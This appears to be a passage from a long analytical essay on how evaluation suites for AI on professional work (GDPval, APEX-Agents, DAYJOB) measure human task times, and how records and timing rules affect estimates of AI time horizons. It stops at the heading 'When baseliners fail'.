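APEX-Agents offers the best check on task writers' estimates. The writers estimated an average of 1.82 hours per task across all 480 tasks, ranging from 1.36 hours in investment banking to 2.40 in law. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks then did 96 of them from scratch, taking 1.37 hours on average. The writers had estimated 1.70 hours for those same tasks, which is 24% too high. (Vidgen and colleagues give 33% because they compare the 96 measured times with the estimate for all 480 tasks.) Doing the tasks also revealed minor faults in the instructions, rubrics or other details of 10% of them.

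An average error of 24% is encouraging, but the errors on individual tasks could be much larger, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average. Errors in either direction flatten a success curve.

DAYJOB's times are rougher. For each healthcare task, the writer chose one of eight ranges, from "one to two hours" to "more than 40 hours". Finley and colleagues took the middle of each range, counted "more than 40" as 40, and got a mean of 13.6 hours. Long tasks pull that mean up. The median task is in the five-to-ten-hour range, but 32% of tasks are in ranges of 20 hours or more. For finance, Surge AI gives an average of 16.6 hours.

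Some developers have found cheaper sources of task times. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which covers office tasks, takes its times from the edit history of the documents that annotators produced as model answers. The history records activity about every three minutes, and the times average around three hours per task. This method captures actual work, but it misses any reading done before the first edit, and the annotators were helping to build the suite. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) uses auditors' estimates of two to twelve hours, which exclude review by a senior colleague and any corrections that follow.

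| Suite | Human time per task | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, 96 tasks | Mean 1.37 hours | Measured, with independent professionals |
| GDPval, 220 public tasks, in Zeinali and colleagues | Median 2.34 hours | Unclear: both "recorded" and "estimates" |
| *The Hard Part Comes After Search* | Mean about 3 hours | Edit history of the model answers |
| GDPval, 220 public tasks, in Patwardhan and colleagues | Mean 6.7 or 9.5 hours, median 5 hours | Self-reported, then checked by reviewers |
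| APEX-Agents, all 480 tasks | Mean 1.82 hours | Experts' estimates |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | 2 to 12 hours | Auditors' estimates |
| DAYJOB, healthcare | Mean 13.6 hours | Writers' estimates, by range |
| DAYJOB, finance | Mean 16.6 hours | Estimates |

### The latest scores

When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 70.9%. Arora (2025) examines this figure in *GDPVAL*.

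The most recent results come from an independent version that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The error margins are about 25 points, so the three are practically tied. The points are Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert wins and losses into a scale. Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash means that judges would prefer Claude's work about 82% of the time. The leaderboard has no rating for human professionals, so it doesn't show whether the best models are now ahead of them or by how much.

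Zeinali and colleagues do compare newer models with professionals, using a model as the judge, but they test only five models, all open-weight (anyone can download them). The strongest, GLM 5.2, won or tied on three of five tasks for lawyers, four of five for nurse practitioners and one of five for registered nurses. With only five tasks per occupation, these differences may well be due to chance.

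Two commercial projects build on GDPval's idea or react against it. Snorkel AI's *GDPVal+ off-the-shelf dataset for real-world professional tasks* covers more than 100 occupations. Snorkel says the tasks average five to ten hours, and the best model listed, Claude Fable 5.1, passes 15.8% of them. In *GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that a suite should cover the fields where AI will be most valuable instead of the whole economy. They include finance and law but omit government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when GDPx launched in early November 2026. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on the suite's 206 tasks.

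Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score on APEX-Agents in early 2026, at 24.0%. Most models were inconsistent. For example, GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts but only 11.0% in all eight. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are useful mainly for understanding the suite.

DAYJOB's results are from September 2026. Finley and colleagues tested 30 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and ran every task five times:

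| Configuration | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6% | 21.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% | 19.8% |
| Median of all 30 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Ten configurations never passed a healthcare task, and seven never passed a finance task.

### Why do the scores differ so much?

A model of December 2025 won more than two thirds of its GDPval comparisons, yet nine months later much stronger models passed fewer than a quarter of their attempts at DAYJOB. DAYJOB's tasks are supposed to take about twice as long, but that accounts for little of the gap. With METR's average software slope of 0.6, doubling the human time would lower a success rate of 71% to about 57%. The requests, the files and the pass mark differ much more than the hours do:

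| | GDPval, public tasks | DAYJOB, healthcare | DAYJOB, finance (50 public tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of request | 337 words | 49 words | 81 words |
| Mean number of files | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Tasks without any file | 43% | None | None |
| Mean number of rubric criteria | 47.5 | 55.7 | 66.1 |
| What counts as success | At least as good as a professional's work | Every criterion met | Every criterion met |

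The shortest GDPval request, at 100 words, is longer than 94% of DAYJOB's healthcare requests. A detailed request tells the AI system where to look, what to produce and often how to do it. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, removing the location of data within files, advice on method and details of the format. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

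This is the cleanest evidence on brief requests, because the underlying tasks stayed the same. But it covers only one model, from 2025, and on the current public tasks a cut of that size would still leave about 140 words, well above DAYJOB's average. Newer models may handle missing context better, but we can't tell from their low scores on DAYJOB, because so many other things differ.

Brief requests make a job longer for people too, so a fair human time has to come from people who start with the same request and files as the AI system. GDPval probably overstates human times, which favours the AI system. Its task writers reported how long each task takes in real life, which may include working out what the client wanted, but the requests they wrote already spelled out most of that. This would also help explain why Zeinali and colleagues report much shorter times for the same tasks. DAYJOB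 could understate human times, because a task writer who knows which of 20 files contains the crucial fact may forget how long a newcomer would spend finding it.

The pass mark probably matters as much as the request. If a model had an independent 97% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all of four criteria 89% of the time, but all of 50 only 22% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, which reduces the effect, but it's still large. DAYJOB's leader would pass around 60% of attempts if meeting 90% of the criteria were enough. In a pairwise comparison, by contrast, a report with several flaws can win if the professional's report has worse ones. Finley and colleagues give no strict pass rate for professionals, so we don't know how far 24.7% is below human performance.

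A win rate depends on whose work the model is compared with. Zeinali and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 matched or beat the work of professionals who used AI only about half as often as it matched or beat the work of professionals who didn't.

Models can score low even when rubrics are short, though. APEX-Agents tasks have about four criteria each and take people less than two hours, yet the best model of early 2026 failed three quarters of the time. Two likely reasons are that the tasks come with large project folders and that their writers revised them against leading models. No published experiment separates the two effects.

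### Time horizons from these suites

There appears to be no published time horizon for GDPval, APEX-Agents or any similar suite, and so no slope to compare with METR's minimum of 0.25 per doubling. A forum post, *GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027*, was inspired by METR's work, but it plots win rates against model release dates and doesn't use task length.

A chart in the GDPval paper comes closest to showing how AI performance changes with task length. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped tasks by self-reported time and found that win rates were highest for tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily for longer ones. This is some evidence that longer professional tasks are harder for AI when it has to produce the finished work.

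Comparisons between professions don't show the same pattern. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash passed 25.9% of law tasks and 26.7% of investment banking tasks, although the experts expected the law tasks to take nearly twice as long. DAYJOB's finance tasks have longer estimates than its healthcare tasks, yet 21 of the 23 configurations that passed any tasks did better in finance. These comparisons are a reason to fit each profession separately, though success could still fall steeply with task length within law or within finance.

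Until recently, outsiders couldn't fit a success curve to GDPval because the times for individual tasks in the full set were not available. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the suite to study how long tasks are in the wider economy, therefore relied on summary figures. Zeinali and colleagues plan to release times and AI results for each of the 220 public tasks, which would be enough for a first attempt at fitting a curve.

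Such an attempt would have to deal with a scoring problem, because METR's 50% is a share of tasks completed, whereas 50% in a pairwise comparison means that the system's work is as good as a professional's. A second, equally good professional would win about half the comparisons at every task length, so there would be no meaningful horizon. A system that was better than professionals at every length would never fall to 50%. To get a horizon in METR's sense, graders would have to judge whether each piece of work is good enough to use, not only which of two is better.

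DAYJOB has a pass mark, but its human times are too coarse and its scores too low to estimate a time horizon reliably. As a rough illustration, suppose every healthcare task takes 7.5 hours, the middle of the median task's range. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 24.7% would then mean a 50% horizon of about two hours if the slope is 0.6, or about 20 minutes if it is 0.25. The shortest range DAYJOB's writers could choose was one to two hours, so the 20-minute figure would lie outside the data.

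## What do occupational databases and time records already supply?

In most existing suites, the people who write the tasks also choose them and estimate how long they take. Occupational databases independently list what a profession does, and law firms, hospitals and government agencies hold records of how long some of that work takes. The lists are good enough for planning what a suite should cover, but they don't show how professionals divide their time. Organisations mostly keep time records for billing or management, and the records cover people who already know the client or patient. The records can reveal a badly wrong estimate of how long a task takes people, but for most kinds of work they can't replace timing people.

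### What O\*NET contains

O\*NET contains 19,281 tasks in nearly 900 occupations, according to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026). Each occupation has about 21 tasks on average, each described in a sentence. People who do the job, or experts on it, rate how important each task is and how often it comes up, from yearly or less to hourly or more. O\*NET also groups tasks into broader work activities, such as analysing data, so that researchers can compare occupations.

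O\*NET doesn't show how long a task takes. A lawyer who drafts contracts every day might spend 20 minutes or six hours a day on them. O\*NET also doesn't supply the files needed to do a task or a standard for judging the finished work.

Researchers often fill these gaps with language models, as the MIT team did when it had GPT-5 write its examples. Two studies used models, rather than timing workers, to estimate how work time is divided. Dominski and colleagues had a model split each task into three to six subtasks and give each one a share of the task's time. Because the shares always add up to 100%, they don't show whether the task takes an hour or a week. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated how workers divide their time among their occupation's O\*NET tasks, including that programmers spend 23% of theirs writing and maintaining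 code.

One O\*NET task for tax preparers, which many accountants also do, is to prepare "simple to complex tax returns for individuals or small businesses". Dominski and colleagues describe the steps as reviewing the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, checking the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission. The same sentence covers all three of these jobs, whose human times are guesses for illustration:

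| Job | Files | Finished work | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for an employee with one job and no other income | Wage statement, last year's return | A return ready to file | 30 minutes |
| Return for a self-employed photographer who works from home and sold some shares | Bank and brokerage statements, 200 receipts, last year's return | A return with business expenses, and a list of questions for the client | 5 hours |
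| Return for a family company with three owners and sales in two states, whose books don't match its bank records | Ledger, bank statements, payroll, list of equipment, owners' agreement | Corrected books, federal and state returns, and a memo on doubtful points | 40 hours |

An AI system with a five-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have an 88% chance of completing the employee's return and a 14% chance of completing the company's. So if a suite's designers pick one example per O\*NET statement, the result depends heavily on which one they pick. It would be better to use each statement as a heading and ask several practising accountants which versions of the task they did last month, what files they had and what they handed over.

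The EU's counterpart, ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations), is less useful for building a suite. It describes about 3,000 occupations, mainly by the skills and knowledge they require, and marks each skill as essential or optional. It doesn't give task durations either, or rate how often people do each task. But it is available in all the official EU languages, and a published table links its occupations to O\*NET's. A team could use the table to find the European counterparts of an American occupation, then ask professionals in Europe which tasks differ.

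### Weighting tasks by working time

Even a complete list of tasks can give a misleading picture if every task counts equally. Consider an imaginary lawyer who spends 50 hours a month on three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Tasks per month | Time per task | Share of tasks | Share of hours | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to clients' emails | 60 | 10 minutes | 85% | 20% | 90% |
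| Contract reviews | 10 | 2 hours | 14% | 40% | 60% |
| Research memo | 1 | 20 hours | 1% | 40% | 20% |

If every task counts equally, the AI system succeeds 85% of the time. If every hour counts equally, it succeeds 50% of the time. The 85% is the chance that a randomly chosen job comes back right, while the 50% is closer to the share of the lawyer's work that the system can do. For questions about jobs or costs, the second figure is usually the relevant one. With $n_k$ tasks of kind $k$, each taking $t_k$ hours, and a success rate of $p_k$, it is

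$$S = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,t_k\,p_k}{\sum_k n_k\,t_k}$$

O\*NET's frequency ratings roughly indicate how often a task is done ($n_k$), but not how long it takes ($t_k$). A survey can measure the product directly, as a share of working time. Before writing the APEX-Agents tasks, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 92 lawyers, 77 management consultants, and 58 financial and investment analysts in this way. Core activities took 47% of their working time. Lawyers spent 50% of their time on core activities and the rest on communications (13%), learning (11%), administration (11%), meetings (10%) and unproductive time (5%).

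The lawyers also estimated the share of core time they spent on each of their core activities. Research came first (25%), followed by reports and memos (16%), contracts and other legal documents (15%), and client contact (11%). APEX-Agents partly matches this pattern. Legal research makes up 29% of its law tasks and contract review 19%, but its single-instruction format leaves out conversations with clients. The match is looser in investment banking, where research takes 14% of core time but only three of the 160 tasks are market or sector research.

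Weighting can correct for too many contract reviews in a suite, but it can't supply a success rate for work the suite leaves out. A suite that represented all of lawyers' core work except client contact would still cover less than 45% of their working time. Developers should publish the share of working time their suite covers next to the results. They could raise it by adding some of the emails and administration, which are often easy to turn into tasks.

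The APEX survey is only a starting point for the weights. Its respondents came from Mercor's own pool of experts, had nearly 11 years' experience on average, and estimated their time from memory. A public defender or a lawyer practising alone in a small town probably divides the week differently.

A more reliable method is to contact professionals at random moments over several months and ask what they are working on. Industrial engineers call this work sampling. The imaginary lawyer's 20-hour memo takes 120 times as long as a ten-minute email, so this method would catch it 120 times as often as any one such email. A plain average of AI success over the tasks collected this way gives every working hour equal weight. Auditors do something similar when they give every dollar, rather than every invoice, an equal chance of selection.

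The sampling has to cover the whole year, especially in accounting. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A suite drawn only from that week would contain far too much tax work.

Sampling work at random moments yields few short tasks, but a success curve needs tasks of many lengths. Designers can add short tasks and give each one less weight when they calculate the overall success rate. The added tasks do little harm to the success curve because it already accounts for task length.

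Choosing tasks because they are easy to write down is much more damaging. A ten-minute email is easy to turn into a task, but a three-week dispute may involve dozens of people and have an outcome nobody can grade. If only the tidiest long tasks get into the suite, AI systems will look better at long work than they are, and the curve of success against task length will be too flat. To limit this, a team can sample real work before considering which tasks would be easy to build, and publish a list of the tasks it dropped and why.

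### What errors in time records do to a horizon

If all recorded times are off by the same percentage, the horizon is off by that percentage too. Random errors flatten the success curve. But if the records overstate the length of short tasks and understate that of long ones, the recorded times cover too narrow a range. The same fall in AI success then occurs over fewer doublings of recorded time, so the curve looks too steep.

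Even accurate time records usually cover someone who already knows the client or patient, such as a lawyer who has advised the client for years or a doctor who saw the patient last month. A task suite should instead time workers with little prior context. METR measured how much longer newcomers take on its own code, but nobody seems to have done the same in law, medicine, accounting or sales, and the ratio of newcomers' times to those of experienced insiders probably varies from task to task.

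### Medicine: Medicare's official times

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has an official time for each of thousands of medical services. This time covers preparation, the service itself (the "intra-service" time) and follow-up. Medicare sets doctors' pay using relative value units, and the units for a doctor's work reflect how long a service takes and how demanding it is.

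Most of these times come from surveys that medical societies run through a committee of the American Medical Association (AMA). Doctors read a description of a typical patient, estimate the minutes for each stage, and compare the service with one they know well. The committee then recommends values to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare and makes the final decision. The doctors answer from memory, and they know that a longer time can mean higher pay for their specialty.

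CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) describes these surveys as "ultimately unreliable", with low response rates and significant discrepancies from empirical data where such data exist. For example, Medicare's payment for many operations includes follow-up visits, but according to CMS, several years of data show that those visits are not taking place. The official totals for these operations therefore include work that isn't done.

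The errors may also differ between kinds of service. In a statement in Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation*, CMS cites two government watchdogs and outside researchers who found that Medicare overvalues certain procedures and undervalues time-intensive services such as primary care. This is only indirect evidence about how long services take, because the values also reflect how demanding the work is. But if the listed times are too long for procedures and too short for primary care, applying the same correction to both won't work.

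For 2026, CMS cut the intra-service times and work values of nearly all services that doctors don't bill by time by 2.5%. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025), CMS wanted to reflect the efficiency doctors gain as they get used to a service, and will recalculate the cut every three years. Dozens of physician organisations objected. The AMA estimates that the cut affects more than 7,000 services, or 95% of those doctors provide, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment*.

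CMS got the 2.5% by adding up five years of a general productivity adjustment from an index of medical practice costs, not by timing anyone. A change this small hardly affects a time horizon, since it equals about five days of AI progress at the recent pace METR measured on software tasks. But the adjustment shows that the official times are partly a tool for setting payments, and anyone who uses them should note which year's figures they took.

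CMS publishes official times for doctors' services, so anyone can use them. They are most useful for services a doctor can perform from a file, such as interpreting a scan. If radiologists in a timed study take four times the official figure, the researchers should check whether the instructions are confusing or the case is unusually hard. But the official times are too rough to replace measured human times. They also don't cover many tasks AI systems could plausibly do, such as summarising a long chart or appealing an insurer's refusal, because doctors can't bill for them separately.

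### Medicine: activity logs

Hospital record systems also log when staff open a chart, write a note or order a test. Researchers can estimate working time from the gaps between these events, but they have to decide how long a gap can be before they stop counting it as work. If a doctor pauses for four minutes while writing a discharge summary, a one-minute cutoff excludes the pause and a five-minute cutoff includes it, whether the doctor was thinking about the diagnosis or chatting in the corridor.

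The logs miss conversations, phone calls and physical examinations, so they work best for tasks that doctors do almost entirely on screen, such as answering patients' messages, summarising charts and writing discharge summaries. They could supply actual human times for these tasks if researchers choose doctors who are very close to low-context workers, with the relevant skills but no knowledge of the patients. A doctor who covers a colleague's inbox for a week, or who has just taken over a ward, fits this description. Hospitals hold the logs, and privacy law restricts who else may see them.

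### Law: billing records

Many lawyers record their time in six-minute units. When clients require it, they also add standard codes for the stage of the case, such as written discovery, and the activity, such as research or drafting. These coded records could give a task suite better weights than the APEX survey's estimates from memory, but only for billable work.

Rounding up to six-minute units distorts short tasks far more than long ones. A two-minute phone call is recorded as six minutes, three times its true length. A ten-hour draft that the lawyer records in five daily entries gains an average of 15 minutes, or 2.5%. Recorded times therefore cover a narrower range than true ones, which makes the success curve too steep. Excluding tasks shorter than an hour removes most of the problem.

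Other errors are harder to correct. Lawyers often fill in their timesheets from memory at the end of the day and combine several activities in one entry. Annual targets for billable hours encourage them to overstate their hours. Partners may also cut hours from an invoice before the client sees it, so researchers should ask for the original time entries. Researchers also have to decide how to count shared work. If a junior lawyer drafts a motion in nine hours and a partner revises it in two, the bill shows 11 hours, but the task suite should use the time one person would need to produce an acceptable motion.

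Law firms rarely share their time records because the entries can reveal confidential advice. In US bankruptcy cases, however, lawyers who want payment from a bankrupt company's estate generally have to file itemised time records with the court, in tenths of an hour. The motions they wrote are usually in the same public court file, so researchers can match a finished document with the hours spent on it. The lawyers have an incentive to claim more hours, although creditors and the court can object. Bankruptcy is also only a small part of legal work. Even so, these files could show whether a suite's estimate for drafting a particular kind of motion is wrong by a factor of three.

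### Accounting: audit budgets

Audit firms set a budget of hours for each part of an audit, such as inventory or unpaid customer invoices, and their staff record time against it. The main bias in these records is probably downwards, because junior auditors who go over budget may worry that they look slow and finish the work in the evening without recording it. In surveys going back decades, many auditors have admitted to underreporting their time.

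Underreporting can last for years because managers use last year's recorded hours to set this year's budget. If a job takes 100 hours and the team records 80, next year's team may get a budget of 80 hours and feel the same pressure to hide the other 20. A horizon calculated from those records would be 20% too short. If the longest and most complicated parts of an audit run over budget most often, the records also understate long tasks more than short ones, which makes the success curve too steep.

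Firms treat detailed hours as confidential, though audit reports in South Korea disclose the hours worked by staff of each rank. Those totals cover a whole audit, so they can't be used to determine how long a person takes on a single task, such as testing whether a sample of invoices is genuine. Researchers could use detailed records from a cooperating firm to check estimates for larger pieces of work, such as those in *FinancialAuditBench*, if the firm also surveyed its staff anonymously about how many hours they left out.

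### Sales: customer databases

Sales teams log calls, emails, meetings and the progress of each deal in a customer database. These logs mostly show when something happened, not how long somebody worked on it. A deal that stays open for 90 days may take a salesperson six hours of work, with the rest spent waiting for the customer. Using the 90 days as the human time would make the task look hundreds of times longer than it is.

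In sales, phone and video systems record the length of each call to the second, but not the time spent preparing for it or writing notes afterwards. Entries that salespeople type in themselves are less reliable. Some people log every call because their manager counts calls, while others update a month of deals on the last day of the quarter. The logs also don't normally show how long it took to write a proposal or research a customer, which are the sales tasks that fit most easily into a suite.

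Employers control these databases, and the software companies that host them hold data from many employers. With permission, a research team could use the databases to see how often salespeople do each kind of task, then ask some of the salespeople to time the written work.

### Human times estimated by AI

Conversations with AI systems offer far more examples than any of these records, but someone has to estimate how long a human would take. In its November 2025 study, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long a professional would need for each task without AI. The average estimate was 1.4 hours overall and 1.8 hours for legal tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) adopted Anthropic's measure of time saved, which divides the estimated time without AI by the time with it. An error in the estimated time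 without AI therefore produces the same percentage error in the result.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates in two ways. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the new estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that the estimates are stable, but not that they are right. For a test against reality, the researchers used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had estimated the time beforehand and then tracked it:

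| Who estimated | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, after seeing ten examples with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A success curve uses the logarithm of human time, and on that scale Claude's estimates track actual times much less closely than the developers' do. Based on the squared correlations, Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation and the developers' for about 45%. Claude's rank correlation is nearly as high as the developers', which is impressive because Claude had only each task's title and description.

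Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones. This makes a success curve steeper, while the random errors in its estimates make it flatter. We can't tell from the published correlations which effect is larger, so the slope of about 0.15 in Anthropic's business data, which also relies on Claude's estimates, could be too high or too low. Anthropic tested the estimates only on software tasks, so nobody knows how accurate they are for work on a contract or a patient's chart.

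Usage data also give a poor picture of how people divide their working time. In the June 2026 report, the latest edition of the Economic Index, managers make up 23% of the Claude users who answered Anthropic's survey, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other things. The report's main text gives no human times, but it shows what people get from Claude. Documents and reports were the most common result of work conversations, at 20%, followed by explanations at 9% and email drafts at 7%. Lists like this could help a team decide what kinds of finished work its tasks should require.

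AI estimates are accurate enough to sort hundreds of candidate tasks into rough length bands before a team pays any baseliners. The team could then time people on a random sample of tasks from each band. Comparing those times with the estimates would provide the missing test of the estimates' accuracy in law, medicine, accounting and sales.

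## How should professionals be timed?

Two teams could honestly time the same contract review and get human times that differ by a factor of ten. One team might hire lawyers who have never heard of the client, pay them by the hour and give them no research database, while the other times the client's regular adviser, who wrote last year's version of the contract. Like errors in time records, these choices can shift an AI system's horizon and change its slope, so a team needs to settle its timing rules before recruiting anyone.

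### Who is qualified

A licence is too weak a requirement for choosing which professionals to time. A divorce lawyer may legally review a software contract, but might spend the first hour finding out which clauses are standard. A stricter rule would accept only people who have done the same kind of task for pay in the past two years. Recent experience matters because even skilled people lose time trying to remember details. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts at METR's tasks, the people being timed spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

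Task times also depend on seniority. A partner might take one hour to finish a review that takes a second-year associate three. Either time is usable, but mixing the two adds random error, which flattens the success curve. The natural choice is to time people at the level that would normally do the task, and the suite should state that level.

The way teams assign tasks to baseliners can also bias the recorded times. If the strongest baseliners get the hardest tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are too short. AI progress then covers fewer doublings of recorded time and looks slower than it is. ErnestScribbler, who reanalysed METR's human times in November 2026, could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data to do so. Teams building a new suite can avoid the problem by assigning each task at random among the baseliners qualified for it.

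### Newcomers and insiders

METR found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as insiders, but it based this on only four repairs to its own code. In the most extreme case, a maintainer took five minutes to write simple comments in ten files, and a contractor took 93. Measured by the maintainer's time, this was one of the easiest repairs, yet AI models failed it in about 30 runs.

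The contractor's time predicted that failure better, but contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. A similar difference could matter more in law, where a newcomer may spend an hour looking up a statute that an AI system can recite. Both would lack the regular adviser's knowledge of which risks the client accepts.

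Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that tasks should be timed on insiders, because employers mostly give work to people who know it. If a task takes a newcomer five hours and an expert insider one hour, it shouldn't count as five hours of human labour. This is right for measuring whether AI can replace a company's own lawyer, but the newcomer's time is more relevant if the company would otherwise send the work to an outside firm.

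Low-context workers are still the better standard for a suite, because they start with the same files as the AI system, while an insider's time depends partly on knowledge that isn't in those files. But the team building the suite should also measure how much faster insiders are. An invented client has no regular adviser, so the team can create one by giving the same lawyer a dozen tasks for that client and recording how quickly the lawyer's times fall.

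### Tools and reference databases

Professionals should have the tools and templates they normally use. Without a legal research database, a drug reference or tax software, they take longer, and the AI system's horizon comes out too long. If a database cuts every research memo from six hours to four, leaving it out makes a horizon based on those memos 50% too long. Few lawyers draft a lease from a blank page, so the task folder should contain the kind of model lease a firm would keep.

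METR gives AI systems the same tools as its human baseliners. That is harder in the professions, where a database's licence may not allow automated access. One solution is to restrict both the professionals and the AI to a fixed collection of statutes, cases or guidelines supplied with the task. The collection has to include plenty of irrelevant material, or the task no longer involves a search.

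Learning unfamiliar software adds time unrelated to professional skill. On METR's tasks of five to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead distorts short tasks most, as rounding does in billing records. Baseliners should do an unscored practice task first. The clock should start when they open the request and files, because reading those is part of the job for the AI system too.

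### May baseliners use AI?

METR banned professionals from using AI tools on HCAST, the largest part of its original suite, and discarded attempts that used them. It allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, where people's average score is the pass mark, so AI help may have raised the score that models have to reach.

In most professional suites, AI help would instead shorten the human times and therefore the horizons. The greater problem is that the unit of measurement would keep changing. An accountant would get a different amount done in an hour with 2026 software than with 2028 software, so horizons from the two years wouldn't be comparable.

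The main human times should come from professionals working without generative AI, because a time horizon is meant to compare AI with human work. Banning AI tools keeps the unit of measurement stable but makes the work less realistic, since many professionals now draft with AI every day and some may get slower without it. A second group could do a sample of the tasks with whatever AI tools they normally use, and the suite would record the tools' names and versions. The second group's results would show how much time an AI system working alone could still save an office that already uses AI.

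Enforcing the ban takes more than an instruction, since search engines, word processors and legal databases now have AI features built in. METR recorded baseliners' screens and audio and reviewed the recordings. A professional suite could add several safeguards:

- Baseliners work on a remote desktop with AI sites blocked and the AI features of permitted software turned off.
- The desktop keeps an edit history, so that reviewers can look for long passages that appear all at once.
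- Anyone who admits to using AI keeps the basic fee. The team discards the time, and the baseliner has less reason to hide what happened.
- A random sample of attempts takes place in a supervised room. If people are much slower there, the remote baseliners may be getting help.

The supervised sessions are there mainly because someone working at home can photograph the screen with a phone and ask a chatbot, which a screen recording won't show.

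### Pay

Witkin's main complaint is that METR paid baseliners by the hour, so slower work earned more. By Witkin's account, they received \$50 to \$100 an hour plus bonuses. Baseliners who succeeded earned a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task. The fastest earned a further bonus of their full hourly rate times the same average.

Suppose a task takes four hours on average and pays \$100 an hour, with a \$200 bonus for success and another \$400 for being the fastest. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of being fastest can expect \$40 from the speed bonus, but earns a certain \$100 by working an hour longer. Most people therefore have a financial incentive to work slowly.

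Kwa and colleagues describe another weakness in the scheme. METR wanted as many successful attempts as possible, and its payments encouraged people to guess or give up early on hard tasks and move on to ones where they expected to earn more. The scheme may therefore have made successful attempts too slow and failures too frequent. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

METR fitted a success curve to its own baseliners and found a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half, although it had paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR thinks the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same data to find the longest tasks on which an AI system is more reliable than people. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The result for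 Claude Opus 4.5 was 444 billion minutes, a figure the post's author warns against taking literally. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, it would be 36 minutes. The range is so wide that the comparison is more informative about the baseliners' motivation than about the model.

For professional work, a fixed fee per task is better than hourly pay, with a large bonus if graders accept the result and no prize for the fastest. A fixed fee rewards speed, and the bonus discourages careless work. Hourly pay is easier to defend for lawyers than for programmers, because many lawyers normally bill by the hour. A team that can't decide could randomly assign the two pay schemes across a few dozen attempts and compare the times.

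METR generally replies to such criticisms that it made judgment calls, and that consistency matters most because the growth rate is the important result. Witkin objects that the errors may differ between short and long tasks. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster but the short ones in about the same time, and true growth would then be slower than METR reports. The evidence so far favours METR on this point. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although none of the variations tested the effect of stronger baseliners on harder tasks.

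A new legal or medical suite can't rely on the same defence, because it has no trend at first and readers will compare its horizon with the length of tasks in their own offices. An error in the level of the horizon, which METR can tolerate, would mislead those readers.

### Working time and waiting time

Professional work often stops until somebody else acts, so a sales deal can stay open for months. Only the working time should count as human time, because waiting for a client doesn't make a task harder. Elapsed time is also worth recording, since a manager may care more about when the work will be ready than how many hours it takes.

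The clock should keep running while a baseliner thinks and stop when they break for lunch. A four-hour task done at home often includes time that could be counted either way, and screen recordings help settle those cases.

If a member of the research team plays the client and answers at once, the measured time leaves out the rereading that a delay would cause. A lawyer who returns to a file after three days, for example, has to reread part of it. A team could delay the answer by a day or more for some baseliners, count the rereading as working time, and compare their times with those of baseliners who got instant answers. The comparison would show whether instant answers make the human times noticeably too short.

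Very long tasks are also a problem because several people can often share them, as with METR's thousand math problems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses a METR colleague's proposal to measure the calendar time a large team would need, which may be a better guide to a task's intrinsic difficulty. Timing whole teams would be expensive. People building a professional suite could instead ask baseliners whether colleagues could have divided the task, and count a review of 500 similar contracts as 500 short tasks.

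### When baseliners fail

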